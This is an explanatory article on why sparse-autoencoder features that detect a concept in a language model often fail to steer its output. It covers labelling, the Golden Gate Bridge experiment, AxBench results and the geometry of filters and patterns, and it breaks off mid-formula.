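# Why a feature that detects a concept may fail to steer a language model's text

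## How a feature is found, labelled and amplified

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The network represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they mean. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks the activations down into a large set of features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that ideally stands for a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code.

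Once researchers have such a direction, they can steer the model by pushing its activations along that direction as it writes. They hope that if a feature becomes active whenever a text mentions the bridge, amplifying it will make the model write about the bridge. Sometimes it does, but often the text barely changes or becomes repetitive before the concept appears. The possible reasons involve how researchers find features and what they change when they amplify one.

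### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of a running vector at the token's position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The running vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

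A stack of blocks follows, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer (a small conventional neural network). Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both compute something from a linear projection of the stream and add the result back in. At any depth, the stream is just the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it.

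After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model either draws the next token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the input and repeats the process.

Information only moves forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar", which can mean a place that serves drinks or a piece of metal. If two sentences both begin with "The bar" and only later words show which meaning is intended, the model's activations at "bar" are the same in both. Earlier tokens and layers produce an activation halfway up the network, and later layers may or may not use it.

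### The sparse autoencoder

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on two hypotheses about why. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network stores concepts as directions in its activations. The superposition hypothesis is that it stores many more of these directions than the activation vector has entries, by keeping them almost perpendicular to one another instead of exactly so. If both are true, any activation vector should be a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and researchers can try to recover that set by training an SAE, which is a shallow network, on the model's activations.

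Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the residual stream vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the active features, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction:

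$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each feature's activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Training methods vary between SAEs. Those in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's open Gemma 2 models, ignore activations below a learned threshold and penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

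The largest of Anthropic's three SAEs had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is not captured by any feature, which matters for steering.

This loss compares $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer and has no term for the later layers, the logits or the next token. It is linked to the model's output only indirectly: a perfect reconstruction would leave the output unchanged. But that depends on the sum of all the features, and it doesn't constrain what happens when someone takes a single $d_i$ out of the sum and multiplies it by ten. Squared error also weights errors equally in every direction, whether or not the later layers are sensitive to that direction. Templeton and colleagues call their objective only a proxy for interpretability, and point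 out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and yet have no function.

Each feature also has two directions, which may differ. The encoder direction $e_i$ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes when active. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the half that detects and the decoder as the half that generates. They consider $d_i$ the better representation of the concept, because a direction that detects a signal well may also reflect other things. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores detection and steering separately, accordingly uses $e_i$ to detect and $d_i$ to steer.

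### Labels

Training yields millions of features, identified only by index numbers. People can read the texts that activate a handful of them, but not all of them, so researchers use another language model to label them. The idea comes from work on neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in the much older GPT-2, with a score for each explanation.

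Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline of this kind for SAE features. It runs the SAE over ten million tokens and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then shows a language model forty excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and the model writes a short description. They estimate the cost at about $200 per million features. Labels based only on the strongest activations are specific but miss the weaker cases, while labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activation can be too broad to be informative.

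Researchers then test the description. In the original method, simulation, a model is given only the description and a passage, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Newer systems use AI agents for the whole loop of describing and testing. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for example, generates several hypotheses about a feature, refines them and ranks them.

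These scores all concern the text that goes into the model. A label could predict a feature's activations perfectly without showing what amplifying the feature does. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed a separate intervention score, which measures how much more probable a label becomes under a scoring model when that model is given text generated with the feature amplified.

### Two directions that start from the concept

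An SAE finds its directions without anyone naming a concept in advance. Two simpler methods, used as comparisons for SAEs, start from a named concept. Each needs two sets of activations, $H^+$ from texts that contain the concept and $H^-$ from texts that do not. Wu and colleagues used 72 texts of each kind per concept.

The difference-in-means vector is the arrow from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it:

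$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

A linear probe is a classifier that computes the probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(h \cdot w)$ that the concept is present, where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ to minimise the cross-entropy $-[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$, with $y = 1$ for tokens from $H^+$ and $y = 0$ for the others. The resulting $w$ is the direction that best separates the two sets, which may differ from the direction that leads from one set to the other. With either method, the dot product $h \cdot w$ gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model.

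### Adding and clamping

The simplest way to amplify a feature is to add its decoder direction to the residual stream at the layer where the SAE sits, and then let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The steering coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much to add. Wu and colleagues express it as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scale it by the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt, so a coefficient of 10 does not give the same steering strength in both papers.

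The other operation, clamping, fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, $x = \hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. They change the one feature inside the reconstruction and leave the error as it was. Without that last step, every intervention would also throw away the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture, and nobody could tell the two effects apart. Because the decoder is a plain sum, everything except the chosen feature cancels:

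$$x' = x + \bigl(c - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping it to $c$ is the same as adding $c\,d_i$. The two operations differ only where the feature is already active, because adding increases the activation by $c$ while clamping raises or lowers it to $c$. Anthropic's team clamped the feature at every token position, and usually had to set $c$ well outside the range the feature reaches on ordinary text. They suspect this is because related features normally become active together, whereas steering changes just one.

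A large enough push ruins the text, so experimenters need some measure of how coherent the result still is. A common one is perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines for a sequence of $t$ tokens as

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Fluent text scores low and word salad scores high. Arad and colleagues score their steered text this way with Gemma 2 9B. The measure has a blind spot, though: one word repeated forever is very easy to predict.

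### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

An experiment by Templeton and colleagues in May 2024 did the most to raise expectations. They set out to show that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. Their best-known example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on similar bridges and other landmarks. The feature also responded to the bridge in several other languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

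The team then clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping also worked on more abstract features. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error. Clamping it to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code, and clamping it to a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug. These results were persuasive because the team had interpreted the features only from the texts that activated them, and the interpretations then held up in contexts where the features would normally have been inactive.

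That same week Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross it. The company called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, as opposed to a prompt or further training. Readers could easily conclude that a feature that responds selectively to a concept can also be used to steer the model's text.

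The paper's evidence supports a narrower claim, because the researchers chose the showcase features for their straightforward interpretations and said they were not representative. They also compared features with difference-in-means vectors built from only a few examples. In five of seven cases, only the feature steered usefully, but they had picked all seven because feature steering already worked there. In an appendix, they measured how much the model's prediction changed on two prompts when they removed each active feature. The size of that change had a correlation of only 0.12 with how active the feature had been. The paper also warns that readers could be misled if a feature's downstream effects differ from what its activation pattern suggests, though the researchers had not seen this happen.

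### Selectivity and strength

Activation selectivity is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present and inactive when the concept is absent. Steering strength is how far, and how reliably, amplifying the feature moves the model's text towards the concept.

Testing whether a feature is selective for a concept requires texts whose content is known independently of the feature. The test has to cover both false positives, where the feature activates on texts that are not about the concept, and false negatives, where it stays inactive on texts that are. A list of top-activating passages can show that the feature's strongest activations fall on the right texts, but it cannot show false negatives, which Templeton and colleagues report were much harder to measure. The negative examples also need to be difficult. Wu and colleagues include texts that use a related word in a different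 sense, which exposes features that track a spelling rather than a meaning.

To measure how strongly a feature steers a model's text, someone has to amplify it and read the output. They should test a sample of features rather than only the successes, and use prompts that don't already call for the concept, since a model asked about San Francisco will mention the Golden Gate Bridge without steering. They should also compare the steered text with unsteered text, count or rate how much the concept appears, and check that the steered text is still readable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) shows that a convincing label can fail both observational and interventional tests. It evaluated GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, and even the most confident ones had high error rates when tested by observation and little to no causal effect when tested by intervention.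 The result does not carry over directly to SAE features, which are supposed to improve on neurons.

A failure to steer is harder to interpret than a success. Templeton and colleagues found that the coefficient needed to produce an interesting change differs from feature to feature, so a feature that does nothing at one coefficient may still steer the text at another.

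## Detecting and steering compared on the same concepts

Testing whether directions that detect a concept well also steer well requires measuring both abilities on the same concepts in the same model. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does this for 500 concepts at a time. In its results, three kinds of direction detect concepts about equally well, but the highest steering score among them is more than five times the lowest.

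### The concepts and the examples

The concepts are short plain-English descriptions sampled from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Wu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about two and nine billion parameters, in the versions trained to follow instructions. They used layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model's 26, and layers 20 and 31 of the larger model's 42. Each of these four layers has its own 500 concepts. Taking the concepts from SAE labels ought to favour the SAEs, because each concept already has a feature that supposedly represents it, while the other methods have to learn it from examples.

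GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the examples that contain the concept. It first classified the concept as belonging to ordinary text, code or mathematics, then answered instructions of that type while working the concept into its answers. The examples without the concept are Gemma's own answers to randomly chosen instructions, and the same ones are used for every concept. For the detection test only, GPT-4o-mini also wrote difficult negatives, in which a related word has a different sense.

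The plain SAE method ignores the training examples and uses the feature whose label supplied the concept.

### Scoring detection

A detector gives a number for every token, but the benchmark needs one number for each passage, so Wu and colleagues take the highest value anywhere in the passage. To turn that into a yes or a no, they would have to choose a threshold, and one threshold might suit some methods better than others. They avoid the choice by using the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true positives against the share of false positives as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, with ties counting as half:

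$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of a passage with the concept and $s^-$ is the score of one without it. Suppose three passages with the concept score 9, 7 and 3, and two passages without it score 5 and 1. The passage with the concept scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 3 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

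AUROC depends only on the ranking of the activations. Doubling every activation would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds. A single highly active token is also enough to mark a whole passage as positive, whereas steering changes the activations at every token.

Sparsity can lower a feature's score on this measure by producing ties, which occur when the feature is inactive throughout both passages in a pair. A feature much narrower than its label would therefore score only a little above 0.5, even if it never gave a false positive.

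### Scoring steering

For the steering test, the experimenters add the direction to the model's activations while it answers general requests from AlpacaEval. These requests are unrelated to the concept, so a good answer has to bring in the concept and still respond to the request. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the request, and whether it is fluent. The experimenters instruct it to ignore grammar, coherence and fluency when it rates the concept.

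The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, $C$ for concept, $I$ for instruction and $F$ for fluency:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

with $S = 0$ if any rating is 0. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give $3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2$, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would again give 1.33. The harmonic mean therefore stops a method from making up for gibberish by mentioning the concept a lot.

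A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The plain SAE features averaged 0.165. Since the lowest nonzero score is 1, at most 16.5% of the answers scored above 0. The rest, at least 83%, got a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

A steering score of 0 doesn't show which rating was zero. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and the model writes two fluent paragraphs about the Golden Gate Bridge, the answer scores 0 because it ignores the request. A good recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0, because the concept is missing. The direction had a large effect in the first case and none in the second, so a direction can score low even when it strongly changes the text.

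For SAE features, the more common problem seems to be that the concept doesn't appear in the text. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at layer 20 of both models with the same judge prompts, and reported each rating, on a scale from 0 to 2, as a change from the unsteered model. On English instructions, at the coefficient with the best overall score, plain SAE features raised the concept rating by only 0.16 points in the 2B model and 0.20 in the 9B model. Relevance fell by 0.15 and 0.30 points, and fluency by 0.13 and 0.23. These losses are too small for most of the answers to have been ruined.

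The coefficient makes a large difference to these results, so Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each method and concept. For each concept, they used five instructions to find the best coefficient and five others to compute the score. A direction therefore can't fail merely because it needed a larger coefficient than the others, provided they tried one that was large enough.

### Similar detection, different steering

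For prompting, a language model writes a short instruction to include the concept, and the experimenters put that instruction before the request. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is a single direction that they train jointly to detect the concept and steer towards it. SAE-A is a variant of the SAE method in which the feature is chosen by how well it detects the concept. The detection column gives the average AUROC over the four sites, and the remaining columns give steering scores.

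| Method | Detection, average | Steering, average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
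| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Plain SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 score within 0.004 of each other on detection, but on steering they score 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543, respectively. All three methods produce one vector per concept at the same layer and use it in the same way. Wu and colleagues also scaled all the vectors to length one and then tuned the coefficient, so the gap comes from the vectors' directions, not their lengths. Many directions can separate texts with a concept from texts without it, but only some of them make the model write about it.

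The linear probe shows the largest gap between detecting and steering. It scores a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it 94% of the time, yet at least nine in ten of its steered answers scored zero. The probe has no separate encoder and decoder, so even a single vector can be very good at detecting and very bad at steering. The mismatch between an SAE's encoder and decoder directions may still matter for SAEs.

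For methods that both detect and steer, Wu and colleagues chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by how well the method detected concepts. A probe trained with other settings might therefore have steered somewhat better. But they tuned ReFT-r1 the same way, and it steered far better than the probe.

The probe's result shows that detecting a concept well isn't enough to steer towards it, but detection may still be necessary. Every direction in the table with a steering score above 0.2 is also an excellent detector, as one would expect if detection were necessary. The three AUROCs are close to the maximum and almost identical, so they couldn't predict much about steering.

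The prompting results help rule out the possibility that the task is nearly impossible or the judge is very strict. When prompted, the same models averaged 0.894 under the same judge, with the 9B model scoring about 1.07, so they can write relevant, fluent text that includes these concepts. The larger model was also much better at this when prompted, while steering with SAE features improved little or not at all with model size. The comparison is a little unfair to the features, though, because a prompt contains the words of the label and so works even if the label describes its feature badly.

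Every direction in the table steers better at the earlier of the two layers in each model. In the 9B model, the steering score for difference in means falls by half between layers 20 and 31.

### Choosing the SAE feature by detection

The plain SAE scores alone are weak evidence about whether good detectors steer, because these features, with an AUROC of 0.695, are not good detectors of the concepts in their labels. The labels may have been wrong, in which case the experimenters were amplifying features for something else.

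SAE-A is the most direct test of that possibility. For each concept, Wu and colleagues recorded every SAE feature's highest activation on each of the 144 training texts and computed the feature's AUROC. They then used the feature with the highest AUROC, whether or not the concept's label came from it.

This greatly improved detection, raising the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The second figure was measured on texts not used in the selection, so it isn't just the result of choosing a feature that scored well by chance among thousands. The steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157, falling at three of the four sites and rising by 0.003 at the other. Such a small change is little evidence that better detectors steer worse, but one would expect steering to have improved if poor detection had been the main problem.

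The comparison is useful because the two methods differ only in which feature they choose. They use the same SAE, concepts, instructions and judge, and both add a decoder direction to the residual stream. Comparing a probe with ReFT-r1, by contrast, means comparing two training procedures.

The SAE-A result is evidence against using detection to choose features, but much weaker evidence against SAE features themselves. SAE-A tries only one feature per concept, from a dictionary of thousands, and selects it without considering its effect on the output. A different criterion might find a feature that steers. Arad and colleagues later filtered SAE features by their effect on the output, and their entry on the benchmark leaderboard kept by Wu and colleagues averages 0.508 on the 9B model.

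An unchanged average could also hide large changes that cancel out, since the new feature may steer much better than the old one for some concepts and much worse for others. Both averages are also so low that there was little room for a decline. If nearly all SAE directions at these layers were weak at steering for some unrelated reason, swapping one for another would make no difference, however well the new one detected the concept.

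GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a feature could also have separated them by detecting GPT-4o-mini's style rather than the concept. Amplifying such a feature would change only the style of an answer. The detection test guards against this to some extent, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote its difficult negatives, and a pure style detector would wrongly give them high scores. But SAE-A chose its features using a training set that did not include these negatives.

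Yang and colleagues removed this cue in their version by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both texts of every pair in answer to the same instruction, once with the concept and once without. SAE-A features still steered no better than plain SAE features. On English instructions, plain SAE features improved the overall score over the unsteered model by 0.074 in the 2B model and 0.079 in the 9B model, SAE-A features by 0.059 and 0.068, and prompting by 0.844 and 1.028. As a control, they built difference-in-means vectors from randomly shuffled labels, which should carry no information about the concept. These vectors changed the score by −0.006 and 0.027, so both kinds of SAE features did slightly better than a meaningless direction. The suite doesn't measure detection, so the results don't show how much better SAE-A features were at detecting the concepts in this version.

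AxBench reports absolute scores rather than gains over unsteered answers. An unsteered answer sometimes contains the concept by chance, especially if the concept is a common word or a kind of punctuation, so part of a score like 0.165 may not be due to steering.

### The SAEs, the judge and the labels

For the 2B tests, Wu and colleagues used SAEs that Google had trained on the base model, before instruction tuning, and applied them to the instruction-tuned model. The tuning may have changed some of the directions, which could have lowered the SAE scores, but probably not by much. The SAEs for the 9B tests were trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, and their steering scores of 0.191 and 0.140 are close to the 2B scores of 0.177 and 0.151.

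The judge is a rather small language model. Wu and colleagues compared it with five people, each of whom rated 30 steered answers from the 9B model. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's ratings, and the people's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The judge therefore agrees with people about as much as they agree with each other, which is only moderately.

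Language-model judges also give inconsistent ratings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgment 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within the judge, which would make any single AxBench rating a poor guide to an answer's quality. Random noise matters much less for the averages, because a method's score at one site is the average over 2,500 answers, from five scored instructions for each of 500 concepts.

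A consistent bias would not average out in this way. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on a different steering method, warns that when one model family both supplies the data and judges the results, the scores may favour behaviour that family prefers. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini does both. This might explain some of ReFT-r1's lead over the probe, because ReFT-r1 learns to make GPT-4o-mini's answers more probable and may pick up its style along with the concept. It is much harder to see how such a bias could hide an improvement from SAE-A, since neither SAE method learns to imitate text.

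The most serious doubt, which Wu and colleagues raise themselves, is about the labels. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with automatically written descriptions. They think these descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss the more abstract concepts. They conclude that the poor SAE results are at least partly due to the limits of automatic labelling, and that SAEs might do better on the benchmark with less shallow labels.

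SAE-A fixes only part of this problem, because it finds a feature that fits the description better but leaves the description unchanged. If a feature represents legal reasoning but its label mentions only the word "pursuant", AxBench tests for the word. A feature that detects the word is easy to find, and the judge then looks for the word in an answer about holiday plans. AxBench would give the legal reasoning feature no credit, even if it steered the model very well towards legal reasoning.

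Shallow labels can't explain all the results in the table, however. The probe, difference in means and ReFT-r1 all worked from the same descriptions, and ReFT-r1 still steered more than three times as well as either SAE method. How much of the remaining gap comes from bad labels is disputed. Jørgensen and Hansen, who select and label features with their own supervised method, argue that AxBench underrates SAEs.

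## Why a direction that detects a concept may not produce it

The linear probe in AxBench was among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. A vector can detect a concept well but steer poorly because detection depends on the activations that reach a layer, while steering depends on how later layers process a change to those activations.

### The formula for a steering effect

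A feature's selectivity depends on its encoder direction and on the values that $e_i \cdot x$ takes across texts with and without the concept. It does not depend on the later layers, so replacing them all with random weights would not change how well the feature detects its concept.

Steering depends on the decoder direction and on the later layers, which turn $x$ into logits. The Jacobian of those layers, $J(x)$, describes how sensitive the logits are to small changes in $x$. It is a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry of the residual stream. Each number in it is the rate at which one logit changes when one entry of $x$ increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Adding $\alpha d$ to the stream therefore changes the logits by approximately

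$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logits} \approx \alpha\, J(x)\, d$$

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses this approximation to motivate forecasts of side effects, and restricts it to small pushes. The encoder direction doesn't appear in the approximation. If $J(x)\,d$ is close to zero, the text won't change, however selective the feature is. If $J(x)\,d$ is large but raises the wrong logits, the text will change in some other way. Since $J$ depends on $x$, the same direction can have different effects after different prompts.

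### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and every activation vector has the form

$$x = s\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1) = (s+n,\; n)$$

Here $s$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and $n$ is unrelated variation, such as how formal the text is. The first entry mixes the two and the second contains only $n$, so subtracting one from the other recovers the concept exactly:

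$$x \cdot (1,-1) = (s+n) - n = s$$

The direction $(1,-1)$ is a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1. Suppose the later layers use only $x \cdot (1,1) = s + 2n$ to compute the logits. Adding $\alpha(1,-1)$ to $x$ changes this value by $\alpha(1-1) = 0$, so it has no effect on the output at any coefficient. Adding $\alpha(1,0)$ changes the value by $\alpha$, the same as increasing $s$ by $\alpha$.

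The direction $(1,0)$ can be a very poor detector because it measures $s + n$. If $n$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the detector's AUROC is about 0.56.

This result depends on which direction the later layers read. If they read along $(1,-1)$, adding $\alpha(1,-1)$ would change the result by $2\alpha$, twice as much as adding $\alpha(1,0)$. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore also steer well, but this is not guaranteed. The direction $(1,0)$ is a safer choice for steering because the activations move along it when the concept appears. In a linear model, adding it has an effect whenever the later layers respond to the concept at all.

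### Filters and patterns

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use the same example for brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both sensors get equally large weights even though the second contains no brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

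They call $(1,-1)$ an extraction filter and $(1,0)$ an activation pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and also suppress everything else, so its weights reflect the noise as much as the signal. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each entry. For a single signal, multiplying the filter $w$ by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$, gives the pattern $a$, up to scale. In the example, if $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated,

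$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(n) & \mathrm{Var}(n) \\ \mathrm{Var}(n) & \mathrm{Var}(n) \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{Var}(s) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points along $(1,0)$.

A linear probe is a filter, and a difference-in-means vector is a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested what lies between them, using a family of directions

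$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class of texts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a filter that cancels as much noise as possible, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They compared the directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To stop any direction from winning just by disturbing the model more, they compared steering effects at an equal amount of change in the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences.

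In all six combinations of model and concept, directions towards the filter end detected the concept best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Directions closer to the difference in means steered best. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means. In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering direction was at the same point as the best detector or closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

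In AxBench, every direction that steered reasonably well was also an excellent detector. But Sadeghi and Becker found that a mediocre detector steered better than a nearly perfect one, so excellent detection isn't necessary for steering. Real filters are not as useless for steering as the one in the example. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. Some directions between these two steered 27% to 56% better, but this gain disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering. They computed their directions from a formula, so the results may not apply exactly to trained probes.

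The difference in means does not always steer better than a probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to control which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows. The difference in means separated the cases best but reached only 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering, and it caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, reached 0.530. A difference in means contains everything that differs between the two sets of texts, including anything that merely accompanies the concept, so how well it represents the concept depends on the texts. Averaging several probes may remove some of what is specific to the texts each was trained on.

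### Separate directions at the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found a related split at the end of the network, where the mathematics is simpler. The logit of each next token $y$ is $h \cdot u_y$, where $h$ is the model's final vector for the context and $u_y$ is a fixed vector for the token. The Jacobian of the logits with respect to $h$ is the table of token vectors, so it is the same in every context.

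For the concept of changing male to female, the difference $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ should point the same way as $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$. This shared direction, $m$, measures the concept because $h \cdot m$ determines how much more probable "queen" is than "king". Adding $m$ to $h$ would also make "queen" more probable relative to "king", but it might change the language or the capitalisation too, because the directions that measure those concepts need not be perpendicular to $m$. Changing only the male-to-female concept requires a different direction $v$, which has a positive dot product with $m$ and a zero dot product with the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently.

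Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for deciding, among other things, which directions count as perpendicular. Theirs makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other, and they estimate it from the covariance matrix $C$ of the token vectors:

$$\langle m, m' \rangle_C = m^\top C^{-1} m', \qquad v = C^{-1} m$$

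Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns a direction that measures a concept into one that can be used to change it. In a test on LLaMA-2 with the prompt "Long live the", adding more of the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most probable next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The relative probability of "king" and "King" hardly changed.

This result resembles the filters and patterns of Haufe and colleagues, but the failure is different: the filter in the two-dimensional example has no effect on the output, whereas adding a measuring direction at the last layer does promote the concept and may change other things too. The evidence that the causal inner product picks out independent concepts is disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, even where they should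 not. If so, it is less impressive that $v$ leaves capitalisation unchanged, because its effect on capitalisation is exactly the inner product of the two measuring directions. Park and colleagues also don't address the middle layers, where researchers usually steer with SAE features.

### Why decoder directions can still fail

An SAE's decoder describes how features combine to produce the activations, so a decoder direction is closer to a pattern than to a filter. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer decoder directions because of this argument, which comes from Haufe and colleagues. But a pattern only steers the text if the later layers respond to it by making the concept more probable.

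Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured these conditions separately. They represent a concept by a set of tokens that express it, and a vector $r$ with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. If $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token, the first-order change in the concept's total probability is

$$\Delta P \approx \alpha\;\sigma_p(Jd)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jd)$$

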